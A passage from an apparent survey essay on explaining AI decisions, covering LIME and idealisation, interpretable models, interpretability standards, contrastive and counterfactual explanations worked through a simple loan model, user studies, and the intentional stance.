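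The weighted sum works nothing like the network, but it is simple, clearly marks what makes no important difference, and focuses on the small changes users tend to care about. Fleisher treats these features as evidence that a misrepresentation is a useful idealisation and not just a mistake. LIME has helped people discover, for example, that a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background.

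Fleisher claims only that there is no objection *in principle*, and admits that different methods often disagree about the same decision and that some can be manipulated. The comparison with physics also overstates how well LIME's limits are understood. Physicists know the conditions under which the gas law fails, such as high pressure, and have more accurate equations to check it against. LIME users can see when the weighted sum fits badly near the original photograph, but this tells them much less about where the method fails than physicists know about the gas law.

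Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a framework for telling successful idealisations from deceptive ones. One unsuccessful case is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped.

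The framework covers an idealisation's purpose, the scientific practice it belongs to, the values behind that practice, the rules that turn those values into a test, and the way the result reaches users. Sullivan mainly applies the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of one such practice, in which an explanation may distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. The ideal gas law passes this test at low pressure and high temperature, because physicists can add terms for the interactions between molecules and show that each contributes almost nothing. Sullivan finds that the leading methods of feature attribution and counterfactual explanation often fail the test.

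Whether a distortion makes a difference depends on the question. A heatmap misrepresents a network that predicts a high-grade tumour only when it detects both enhancement and swelling. It could still be a good idealisation for a developer who only wants to know whether the network relies on the tumour, but a deceptive explanation for a doctor whose patient has only one of the two signs.

Strevens' rule is stricter than Fleisher's. The model of the bats ignores factors that make a difference, such as limited resources, so that one causal pattern stands out. Biologists can use it safely because they know what it ignores. A loan applicant who gets a LIME chart usually doesn't know what the chart ignores, and could be deceived without anyone intending it. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) attributes deceptive explanations partly to technical limitations, cognitive biases and the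 priorities of organisations. So an explanation for the public probably shouldn't leave out a real cause that bears on the recipient's question, unless the recipient knows it is missing.

### Models that people can read

For high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical care, Rudin recommends using a model that people can read directly, so that the explanation and the mechanism are the same. This advice doesn't depend on the claim that all explanations are wrong.

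Rudin argues that, contrary to what many developers assume, an interpretable model need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and previous convictions. A model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter 1% of those incorrectly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which many judges may not know. If they used the three rules instead, they could see that seriousness was left out.

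Readable models can even be more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The significant improvements came from interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data that the team could correct.

Fleisher agrees that readable models are preferable when they perform just as well, but many developers find them noticeably less accurate at tasks such as image recognition and translation. A court can follow Rudin's advice and use a readable model to predict rearrest. But general-purpose language models such as Claude have no readable replacement, so people who rely on them need explanations of models that nobody can read.

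### Standards for explaining internals

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the work of researchers who study such models from the inside to a natural science that tries to find out how networks apply what they learned in training to new inputs. Satisfying laypeople isn't its main aim. They count an explanation as valid only if it is about the model itself, not the software around it, and refers to things that exist in the model. It must also give a causal chain without gaps and make predictions that could prove false. "Most of the squares were yellow" would fail because it leaves out the causal chain.

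Explanations that look valid can still conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. To choose between rival explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow standards from the philosophy of science, which they call explanatory virtues. They include simplicity because they think simpler explanations are more likely to be true, whether or not people find them more satisfying.

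Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation *E* has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

The first term measures how well *E* fits the data, and *k*(*E*) is the complexity of *E*. Suppose Claude gave a total with the wrong last digit, contrary to the two-path account. A defender of that account could add an exception for that sum, which would improve the fit but make the account more complex. If the improvement outweighed the added complexity, the original account wasn't hard to vary.

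Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that account for several observations together. The feature for "6 plus 9" meets this standard because it helps explain both the last digit of 95 and the year the model predicted for the journal *Polymer*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that most work on such pathways examines one pathway at a time and rarely looks for general laws.

The method they find most promising, compact proofs, turns an explanation of a model into a mathematical guarantee that the model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Checking every possible input gives a tight guarantee but takes a huge amount of computation. A faithful account of the mechanism shortens the proof and weakens the guarantee less than an unfaithful one would, so the length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee together measure how good the explanation is. Nobody yet knows how to get useful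 guarantees this way for much larger models.

Even by these standards, an explanation can describe groups of neurons instead of individual ones. Researchers can treat each group as one variable in a simpler causal model, provided that interventions on the group correspond to interventions on the variable. The explanation "It counts the yellow squares" passes this test for the counting program, because changing the stored total partway through changes the answer as expected. It fails for the program that crosses off pairs, which has no total to change. This test applies Woodward's idea to the steps inside a model as well as to its inputs.

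Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that which explanation is best still depends on people. Guaranteeing that a model is safe takes more detail than roughly steering it, and an explanation has to use concepts that its readers have or can learn. Some of a model's concepts might be alien, meaning that people could never understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand everything important in such models, but they offer no argument for this, and they accept that their field would be in serious trouble if even a weaker version were false. Even if SmartCredit had refused Lucie because of a property that no one could understand, the bank could still rerun the model with a higher income on her application and tell her whether she would have got the mortgage.

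## Contrast and the choice of causes

Telling Lucie whether a higher income would have got her the mortgage might not answer her question. She might be wondering why the bank turned her down when it had just lent money to a colleague on the same salary, which her income can't explain. To pick the right causes, the bank has to know what Lucie is comparing her refusal with.

### Questions that contain a "rather than"

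In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen breaks a why-question into three parts. The *topic* is the fact someone wants explained, for example that an electrical conductor has warped. The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The questioner may wonder why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. One person may want to know which events led to the warping. Another may already know those and want to know the standing conditions, such as a magnetic field, that allowed the events to have this effect.

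In symbols, the question is *Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩, and a direct answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". The answer is true if *P* and *A* are true, every other member of *X* is false, and *A* stands in the relation *R* to the topic *P* and its contrast class *X*. A question can therefore be mistaken. If the bank had turned down Lucie's colleague too, nothing could explain why it refused Lucie rather than the colleague, and the right response would be to correct her.

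The same words can express several questions. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses the example of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" may explain why he ate it rather than throwing it away, but not why he ate it rather than some other fruit. To explain the choice of fruit, van Fraassen suggests that Eve offered him an apple.

The relevance relation is the controversial part. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limits on it, so almost anything could explain almost anything. A bank could declare astrology relevant and say it refused Lucie because of the position of Saturn. Van Fraassen does have a second step, in which people judge how good an answer is in light of the science they accept, but the astrological reply would still count as an answer.

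The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes two claims about people's interests. The first is that interests determine which contrast people want explained, which traditional theories can easily accept. The second is that interests also determine whether a given answer counts as an explanation once the question is fully specified. Explanations of AI models require only the first claim. The recipient can choose the comparison, and the model's workings then determine which answers are true.

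Lipton's *Making a Difference* proposes that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first (the fact) that has no counterpart in the case of the second (the foil). He calls this the difference condition. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If both men had untreated syphilis, it still caused Smith's paresis but doesn't explain the difference between them. The method resembles a controlled experiment, in which a scientist compares two cases that are alike except in one respect.

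The philosopher David Lewis proposed a different test, in which the explanation must cite a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil if the foil had happened. Lipton shows that this test accepts too many causes. Smith's syphilis passes even when Jones also had syphilis, because Smith's syphilis would not have caused Jones's paresis.

### One refusal and several answers

A small loan model shows how much depends on the foil. It gives each applicant the score

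score = 0.4 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.2 × years employed

with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars, and it approves anyone who scores at least 1.5. The table gives the contribution of each feature for three applicants.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years employed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 (+1.6) | 3 (−0.9) | 2 (+0.4) | 1.1 | Refused |
| Ben | 4 (+1.6) | 1 (−0.3) | 2 (+0.4) | 1.7 | Approved |
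| Carla | 7 (+2.8) | 5 (−1.5) | 3 (+0.6) | 1.9 | Approved |

Income contributes most to Ana's score, so a feature attribution that lists these contributions would put income first. But if Ana wants to know why the model refused her rather than Ben, income is irrelevant, because they earn the same and differ only in debt. Her larger debt puts her score 0.6 below Ben's, which is more than the 0.4 she needed for approval.

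Lewis's test would count Ana's modest income as an explanation, because it is one cause of her refusal and *her* income would not have caused a refusal for Ben. Lipton's condition rules it out here, since Ben's income is just as modest.

The comparison with Carla is harder. Carla has a higher income and has worked for longer, but she also owes more. Lipton says his account leaves open cases like this, where several differences work together or against each other. For a weighted sum, we can check each difference separately. With Carla's income, Ana would have scored 2.3 and got the loan. With Carla's three years of employment, she would have scored 1.3 and still been refused. So "Carla earns more" is a good short answer, and "Carla has worked for longer" is a poor one. In a neural network, the effect of income might depend on debt, and checking one difference at a time could miss this.

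### The smallest change that would win approval

Lipton thinks a question about two people is often about only one of them. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones has paresis wants to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that healthy Smith, so Jones serves as a substitute. When someone asks why Ana was refused a loan and Ben wasn't, Ben is a substitute for an Ana who got the loan. With a computer model we don't need the substitute, because we can change the numbers on Ana's application and run the model again. A counterfactual explanation reports a change that would have altered the result.

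There are many such changes, though. Lipton remarks that it is unclear what would have been different beforehand if a runner had lost a race instead of winning it. If the model had approved Ana, she might have had a higher income, less debt, a longer employment record or some mixture of these. Methods for counterfactual explanation usually deal with this by looking for the approved application closest to the real one.

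Ana is 0.4 short. To find how much a single feature would have to change, we divide 0.4 by its weight:

- Income would have to rise by 0.4/0.4 = 1, from $40,000 to $50,000.
- Debt would have to fall by 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, from $30,000 to about $16,700.
- Employment would have to rise by 0.4/0.2 = 2, from two years to four.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on the units, even though Ana and the model stay the same. If money is measured in tens of thousands, the income change is smallest, at 1. If it is measured in thousands, the income change is 10 and the debt change is 13.3, so the two extra years are the smallest change.

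The usual formula, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell published in 2017, deals with this by scaling each feature. It looks for the input *x*′ that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the real application, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the score we want, in this case 1.5. The first term is a penalty for missing that score. The second is the distance from the real application: the size of the change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies between people, and added up over the features. (The measure of variation is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median.)

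Suppose incomes typically vary by $10,000, debts by $20,000 and employment by two years. The three changes then have distances of 1, 0.67 and 1, so the debt change is chosen because it has the smallest distance. The number *λ* sets the weight of the penalty for missing the target. If *λ* is too low, the search stops short of the target, because a slightly smaller change reduces the distance by more than it adds to the penalty. In this example, the search ends 0.83/*λ* below the target. Ana's score would reach only 1.42 with *λ* = 10 and 1.49 with *λ* = 100, so the program has to keep raising *λ* until the result is close enough.

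The choice of distance also affects how many features change. Minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to change only one or a few. Minimising the sum of squared changes in the original units would instead give Ana a mixture of about $5,500 more income, $4,100 less debt and three more months of work. Most people would find "owe $13,300 less" easier to remember. Both statements are true of the model, so the designer can choose the simpler one.

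Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse. A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation describes a different input. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, point out that the distinction is less clear when a model has only two possible outputs, as with the loan. The distinction is clearer when a model recommends one of several treatments. A doctor who asks "Why drug A rather than drug B?" may want to know that A interacts less with the patient's other medicines, and may not care which hypothetical patient should get B.

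### How people choose among causes

The foil rules out some causes but often leaves several. In 1986, the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people then pick whichever remaining cause was abnormal. For example, the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* required both faulty seals and oxygen in the air. People cite the seals because oxygen is present at every launch, while faulty seals are unusual.

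What is abnormal depends on the comparison. Lipton repeats an example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government's failure to store enough food. The drought distinguishes this year from other years in India, and the lack of stores distinguishes India from other countries. Ana's debt might likewise stand out among her neighbours but look ordinary among recent medical school graduates.

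People also care how many causes an explanation needs. In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants about an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two other diseases that each caused one. When nothing else distinguished the explanations, people preferred the single disease. Lombrozo then told participants how common the diseases were. Suppose, for example, that one alien in 1,000 has the single disease and one in 20 has each of the others, independently. One alien in 400 then has both of the others, so the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease. Participants needed disproportionately strong evidence that the pair was more likely before they favoured it. Those who chose an unlikely single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was.

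Ten years later, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they asked people to rate real explanations, many of them from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations of complicated things. Simplicity didn't predict which explanations people thought were good, and people preferred explanations that cited more causes. The researchers suggest that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable.

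The two findings may well be compatible. In Lombrozo's experiments, the single disease fully accounted for both symptoms, so a second disease would have added nothing. But when most people are given a single cause for a war or a recession, they still wonder why it was enough. If the two findings are compatible, designers shouldn't assume that people want the shortest explanation of an AI model. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) also cites evidence that whether an explanation is good depends on the learner's goals.

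Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas (2023) propose a formal model of how people single out one cause. In the model, people imagine other ways things could have gone, favouring possibilities that are likely in general and similar to what happened. They then judge a factor to be the cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across those possibilities. Quillien and Lucas found that the model fitted both earlier data and their own new experiments.

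We can apply this to the two tumour networks, one of which predicts a high grade only if a scan shows both enhancement and swelling, while the other needs only one of them. Suppose that 20% of scans show enhancement, 80% show swelling and this scan shows both. In each imagined scan, let each sign stay as it is half the time and otherwise appear at its usual rate. Enhancement is then present in *p* = 0.6 of the imagined scans and swelling in *q* = 0.9. If the network needs both signs, the correlation between enhancement and a high-grade prediction is

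√[*q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*)] = 0.88

and the correlation for swelling, with *p* and *q* swapped in the numerator, is 0.36. If either sign is enough, the correlations are 0.25 for enhancement and 0.61 for swelling. So people should cite the rare sign for the first network and the common sign for the second, though the scan and the prediction are the same. This is more than the heatmap could convey. But a doctor who hears only "because of the enhancement" still wouldn't know that the first network needed the swelling too.

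### Computational models of explanation

Computer scientists had written programs for choosing explanations well before this, and often defended them by saying that the results looked right. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) tested four of these programs against other people's intuitions in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*. All four work on a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each.

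Participants read stories with the same structure as two such networks. In one, they had to explain why an alien had a disease, given facts about a genetic risk and a vaccine. In the other, an alien had a fever that required two proteins. Disease A produced both proteins, disease B produced one, and diseases C and D each produced the other. Some participants read equivalent stories about lakes. Pacer and colleagues excluded people who failed reading checks, which left 109 participants. Each wrote down the explanation they thought was best. The table shows how well each program's ranking of explanations correlated with how often people gave them.

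| Program | What makes an explanation rank highly | Vaccine story | Fever story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Probable Explanation | The full set of unobserved facts is probable, given the event | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Explanation Tree | The chosen facts are probable, given the event | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | The event is more probable under this explanation than under its rivals | 0.83 | 0.20 |
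| Causal Explanation Tree | Bringing about the causes would make the event more probable | 0.93 | 0.22 |

The last two programs did much better on the vaccine story, which fits Miller's point that the most likely explanation isn't always the best one for a person. On the fever story, none of the correlations was statistically significant. The Causal Explanation Tree gave the same top score to all 38 explanations that guaranteed a fever, but 43% of people chose B and C together and 40% chose A alone. This also counts against the idea that people prefer simple explanations, since B and C together was more complicated and less likely than A alone.

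In a second experiment, 165 people rated explanations instead of writing them, and the same two programs scored highest. The differences were smaller. On the fever story, the top two scored 5.60 and 5.43 out of 7, and the others scored 5.26 and 4.99.

These programs start with a correct causal diagram, which nobody has for a large language model. The results suggest how to choose from a set of causes once someone has found them.

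### Tests with AI systems

In a 2022 study, the psychologist Ruth Byrne and her colleagues Greta Warren and Mark Keane tested counterfactual explanations of AI decisions on 127 volunteers. A simple system predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and volunteers saw either counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or, in the control group, descriptions that explained nothing. Counterfactual explanations helped volunteers predict the system's decisions better than the control descriptions did, but no better than causal explanations. Volunteers still found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted them more. They also understood explanations better when they mentioned a category, such as whether someone had eaten, than when they mentioned a quantity. An explanation that mentions a quantity, such as "Owe $13,300 less", may therefore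 be harder to learn from than it looks.

Those explanations didn't depend on what the recipient had been thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tried to predict what that would be. Their 628 participants had to choose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI system recommended pilates for her. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive one noted that many people would choose resistance training, and that pilates does more for flexibility.

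To find the likely mistake, the researchers trained a second model on choices that other laypeople had made without help. They then compared the two exercises much as we compared Ana with Ben, by multiplying each feature by its weight and subtracting. GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences.

Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without the system, then five more alone. Adjusted for initial performance, the share of correct answers in the last five was 47% for people who had seen contrastive explanations, 39% for those who had seen ordinary ones and 32% for those who never had help. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant.

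It is less clear that predicting the mistake helped. When the researchers picked the foil at random, participants got 41% right, and the difference from the result with the predicted foil was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09). However, the random exercises were often sensible alternatives. The prediction was also for an average person, so a model of each individual might do better.

The contrasts did not reduce overreliance. Participants followed 58% of the system's wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. When the system was wrong, people who used it chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the choice of foil partly explains this. In these cases the system recommended a common mistake and compared it with an even worse choice, so the explanation never mentioned the right answer.

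The explanations of wrong suggestions also weren't faithful to how the system had arrived at those suggestions. The researchers picked them using the model of laypeople's choices, but worked out the contrasts using weights from an expert's choices. The experiment is good evidence that contrasts can teach people about exercise, but not that they teach people how a model works.

In a small 2013 study, Todd Kulesza and colleagues looked at this second kind of learning using a program that recommended music. They varied how *sound* the explanations were (how accurately they described the program) and how *complete* they were (how much of it they described). Completeness mattered more than soundness for how well people understood the program, and people thought the more complete explanations were worth the effort. Very unsound explanations took more mental effort and lost people's trust. This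 suggests that explanations can leave out too much, at least when people want to control a system they will keep using.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a case where showing people more of the model did harm. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that was a weighted sum, like the loan model. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw the weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

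People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, so it had the highest simulatability. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though on typical apartments people would have done better on average by copying the model.

The more worrying result came from an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error *less* than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

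The researchers suspected that people were too focused on the weights to notice the strange apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note about the apartment's unusual layout, and the harm from showing the weights almost disappeared.

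The note is a good example of useful selection because it highlighted an abnormal condition, as a person would. However, it described the apartment and added no new information about the model. Listing every weight was sound and complete, but the real problem was a factor the model did not use, so no list of the factors it used would have included it.

### When selection hides a cause

Leaving out a cause is usually harmless if that cause will stay the same in the cases the recipient cares about. We can say that a match lit because someone struck it, without mentioning oxygen, because the next match will probably have oxygen too. The doctor whose next patient has enhancement but no swelling can't assume that the omitted cause will stay the same, and neither can anyone who changes several things at once.

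Suppose the bank tells Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of $50,000. This is true if her debt and her years of employment stay the same. Ana finds a new job that pays exactly $50,000 and applies again. But the bank counts only years in the current job, so her two years drop to zero. Her new score is 2.0 − 0.9 + 0 = 1.1, the same as before. Nothing in the explanation was false, but it left out the cause she needed to know about. Adding "if you stay with your current employer" would have fixed this.

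A contrast can also hide a cause that both sides share. Suppose Ana and Ben both returned to work two years ago after a break to look after their children, and the bank ignores any work before a break. If it had counted two of Ana's earlier years, she would have scored 1.5 and got the loan. Comparing her with Ben won't reveal this, because the rule lowered his score by the same amount. Ana would have to compare herself with someone who never took a break, or ask why the bank counts years this way rather than another. A regulator looking for discrimination would want that comparison even if Ana never thought of it.

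The choice of foil therefore gives the explainer some power. A bank that would rather talk about debt than about parents can always compare Ana with Ben, and everything it tells her will be true. The bank would find it harder to mislead her this way if she could pick the comparison herself, or at least ask for a second one.

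## Explaining by reasons, purposes or causes

When the loan model refused Ana, the bank could explain it by pointing to her debt. A human loan officer would probably have added, "I was worried you'd miss payments, and I don't want to make loans we won't get back." That explanation cites a belief and a desire. People explain each other's behaviour this way all the time, and they often do the same with machines. Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation can be true of an AI model.

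### How people explain behaviour

According to Miller, the psychologist Bertram Malle has the most influential theory of how people explain behaviour. It distinguishes intentional from unintentional behaviour. People explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping, only by its causes. They explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons, by the background to those reasons, or by whatever allowed the action to succeed.

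Suppose a driverless car turns a corner and stops at a crossing where two pedestrians are waiting. The table applies Malle's scheme to the stop.

| Kind of explanation | What it cites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The beliefs, desires or values on which the agent acted | "It saw two people waiting and wanted to let them cross." |
| Causal history of reasons | What lay behind the reasons, such as personality or culture | "Its developers trained it to be cautious near crossings." |
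| Enabling factor | What made the action succeed | "It had already slowed down for the corner." |
| Cause | What produced unintentional behaviour | "A fault cut the power to its motor." |

The last explanation only makes sense if the car didn't stop on purpose. English speakers also make this distinction when they ask about someone's reasons for choosing a book but about the causes of a fall.

People usually leave out a belief if it is obvious. If everyone can see the pedestrians, "to let them cross" is enough to explain why the car stopped. If the car stopped for a shop mannequin, the informative part of the explanation is its belief that the mannequin was a person.

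The kind of explanation also affects how people see the agent. A reason explanation presents the agent as rational and aware of what it was doing. A causal history doesn't, so it can make the agent seem less in control. After a crash, a company could say "The car believed the road was clear" and leave out its own role, even if "We trained it on too little night driving" were also true.

### Purposes attributed to driverless cars

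In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. People described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Maartje de Graaf and Malle expect people to treat artificial agents similarly, and Miller relies on their argument when he says that people will want human-like explanations from machines.

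Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied how people explain driving. Fifty-four people each watched seven short animations out of a set of 14. The researchers told half of them that the blue car drove itself, and simply called it a car for the rest. For each scene, participants described what the car did and then answered three questions:

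- Why did it take these actions rather than others to reach its goal?
- How did the scene influence it?
- What changes to the scene would have made it act differently?

Another 382 people rated the 986 usable answers to these three questions. Each rater saw 13 answers about one scene, and each answer got five to seven ratings.

Answers about purposes and influences both scored slightly higher than answers about changes, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 in the researchers' statistical model. So asking about purposes produced no better explanations than asking about influences. But raters preferred answers that seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question the writer was answering. This predicted their ratings better than the number of causes or any mention of other road users or the road layout.

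People also brought up purposes without being asked. In 38% of the plain descriptions, they used phrases such as "in order to" or "to let". That count is rough because the most common phrase was "wait to", which is hard to avoid when describing a car stopped at a crossing.

The comparison with counterfactuals wasn't quite fair. Participants who answered the question about changes had not been asked for an explanation, but raters judged their answers as explanations of the car's behaviour. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that counterfactuals can also express purposes. For example, "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" gives the reason for stopping, while "If nobody had been crossing, the car would not have stopped" gives the trigger. They also suggest that people in the drink-driving study preferred counterfactual explanations because that system applied a simple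 rule, so people had little cause to think of it as an agent.

Explainers mentioned purposes about as often for the self-driving car as for the ordinary one, which supports de Graaf and Malle. Gyevnar and colleagues also conclude that purposes are equally satisfying in explanations of humans and machines, but their evidence for this is weaker. Every rater's questionnaire referred to a self-driving car, so nobody rated an explanation while thinking of a human driver. The scenes were animations, so nobody could check an explanation against the internals of a real driving system, and the explanations people found satisfying may differ from the true ones.

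### What purposes and mechanisms help people predict

People explain behaviour by purposes partly because purposes are good for predicting it. In Lombrozo's example, Romeo would have climbed a wall or knocked it down to reach Juliet, while iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at the wall. Heider called this feature of intentional action *equifinality*, meaning that the goal stays the same while the route changes. Someone who knows that a driver intends to get home can predict that she will take another road if her usual one is closed, without knowing which roads she normally takes.

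Knowing a system's mechanism helps with some predictions that knowing its purpose does not. Suppose a driverless car is going to the station, using a map it downloaded last month. If it detects roadworks ahead, we can expect from its purpose that it will find a way round them. But if a bridge on its route closed last week, only someone who knows about the old map would expect the car to drive up to the bridge before detecting the closure. Knowing the purpose may be enough for a passenger, but an engineer looking for likely failures needs to know about the map.

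People can also see purposes where there are none. Gyevnar and colleagues cite evidence that adults sometimes accept purposes as explanations of inanimate processes, especially when they are in a hurry. So the fact that people like to explain a machine by purposes is not good evidence that it has any.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to use this vocabulary without first determining what is inside the machine. He distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The *design stance* uses what its parts are for, as most people would with a chainsaw. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

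Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. In principle, one could predict its next move from the flow of electrons or from millions of lines of code, but it is far easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and the position and wants to win. There may be 20 or 30 legal moves, and a good player can guess that the computer will choose one of the best four. Dennett counts anything we can usefully predict this way, in many situations, as having beliefs and desires, whether or not a separate part of it stores each one.

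This is a middle position between saying that AI models have reasons just as people do and saying that talking about their reasons is always a mistake. Talking about a model's reasons is justified where it predicts behaviour well and saves effort, whatever the internals are like.

### Beliefs and aims for a parole classifier

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli applies the intentional stance to networks that classify people or things. He argues that a short explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified.

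Zerilli's first argument, like Cappelen and Dever's, compares machines with people. If a machine takes over a person's job, we should hold it to the same standards unless there is a good reason not to. Neural networks are opaque in much the same way as brains, so he sees little sense in demanding a radically different kind of explanation from them.

Such explanations are also useful in themselves, because they are short and support predictions. When a council bans tall buildings, residents learn much more from hearing that the council wanted to protect local recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so than from seeing scans of the councillors' brains. Predictions also help check an explanation, because if certain factors really explain a decision, they should lead to the same decision again. Zerilli asks only that these predictions be at least as accurate as those we can make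 from the reasons people give.

He then describes what would count as beliefs and aims in a network that assesses prisoners for parole. Its beliefs include the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training, for example that prisoners over 21 are high risk if their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. From this and two similar rules, we can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scored 7 will count as low risk.

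The network's aim is to assign a risk score. Zerilli admits that stating this aim is rather trivial, but argues that we still need to do it. Knowing what someone believes about reoffending doesn't tell us what they will do unless we also know that they sit on a parole board. A human board member might secretly be helping a friend, but Zerilli thinks these networks are too simple to have hidden motives.

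Methods such as LIME can uncover some of a model's learned beliefs. Zerilli puts the snow example in the first person: "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf", and this image had snow. Snow isn't a property of wolves, so anyone can see the reason is bad.

He allows that some cases need a deeper explanation. Engineers can't repair a malfunction without knowing how the system works. Puzzling correlations also need a deeper explanation. For example, a model may predict that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia, but knowing that it "believes" this doesn't tell a doctor whether to act on it. The doctor needs to know that asthmatics probably do better because hospitals treat them more aggressively.

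Zerilli is right to demand that explanations predict behaviour, but his parole example doesn't fully meet that demand. His other two rules are that many previous offences mean high risk and that good behaviour means low risk. Suppose a 40-year-old committed an offence that scored 9 and has behaved well in prison. The rule about seriousness gives a high risk and the rule about behaviour gives a low one, so the list of beliefs doesn't predict the decision. We would also need to know how much weight the network gives each belief.

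An explanation that accurately predicts a model's outputs may not be enough either. Zerilli discusses Rudin's example of an explanation that cites race when the model uses only age and criminal history. He grants that it would be somewhat misleading but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. It might be valuable to a statistician studying discrimination, but not to a prisoner who wanted to know what would have changed the score.

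Zerilli also concedes that explanations without talk of beliefs are just as good if they are equally short and accurate. Such explanations of classifiers usually can be. For example, "It labels pictures with snow as wolves" is shorter than a version that attributes a belief to the classifier, and it predicts the same labels. His argument therefore supports short, testable explanations more than it supports talk of beliefs and aims.

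### Reasons that settle a disagreement

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) link explanations that give reasons to human responsibility. They imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, who thinks an applicant called April should be among the top three, but a hiring system with a good reputation leaves her out. The system may be biased against black women, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert's own reasons aren't conclusive, so without an explanation his choice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that he would not be directly responsible for it.

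Baum and colleagues distinguish *normative* reasons, which are facts that favour an action, from *motivating* reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, whether or not they are true. If I eat spinach because I wrongly think it is a good source of iron, the iron is a motivating reason but not a normative one. Herbert needs the system's motivating reasons so that he can check whether they are good ones. They define motivating reasons loosely, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output, so the system doesn't have to be aware of anything.

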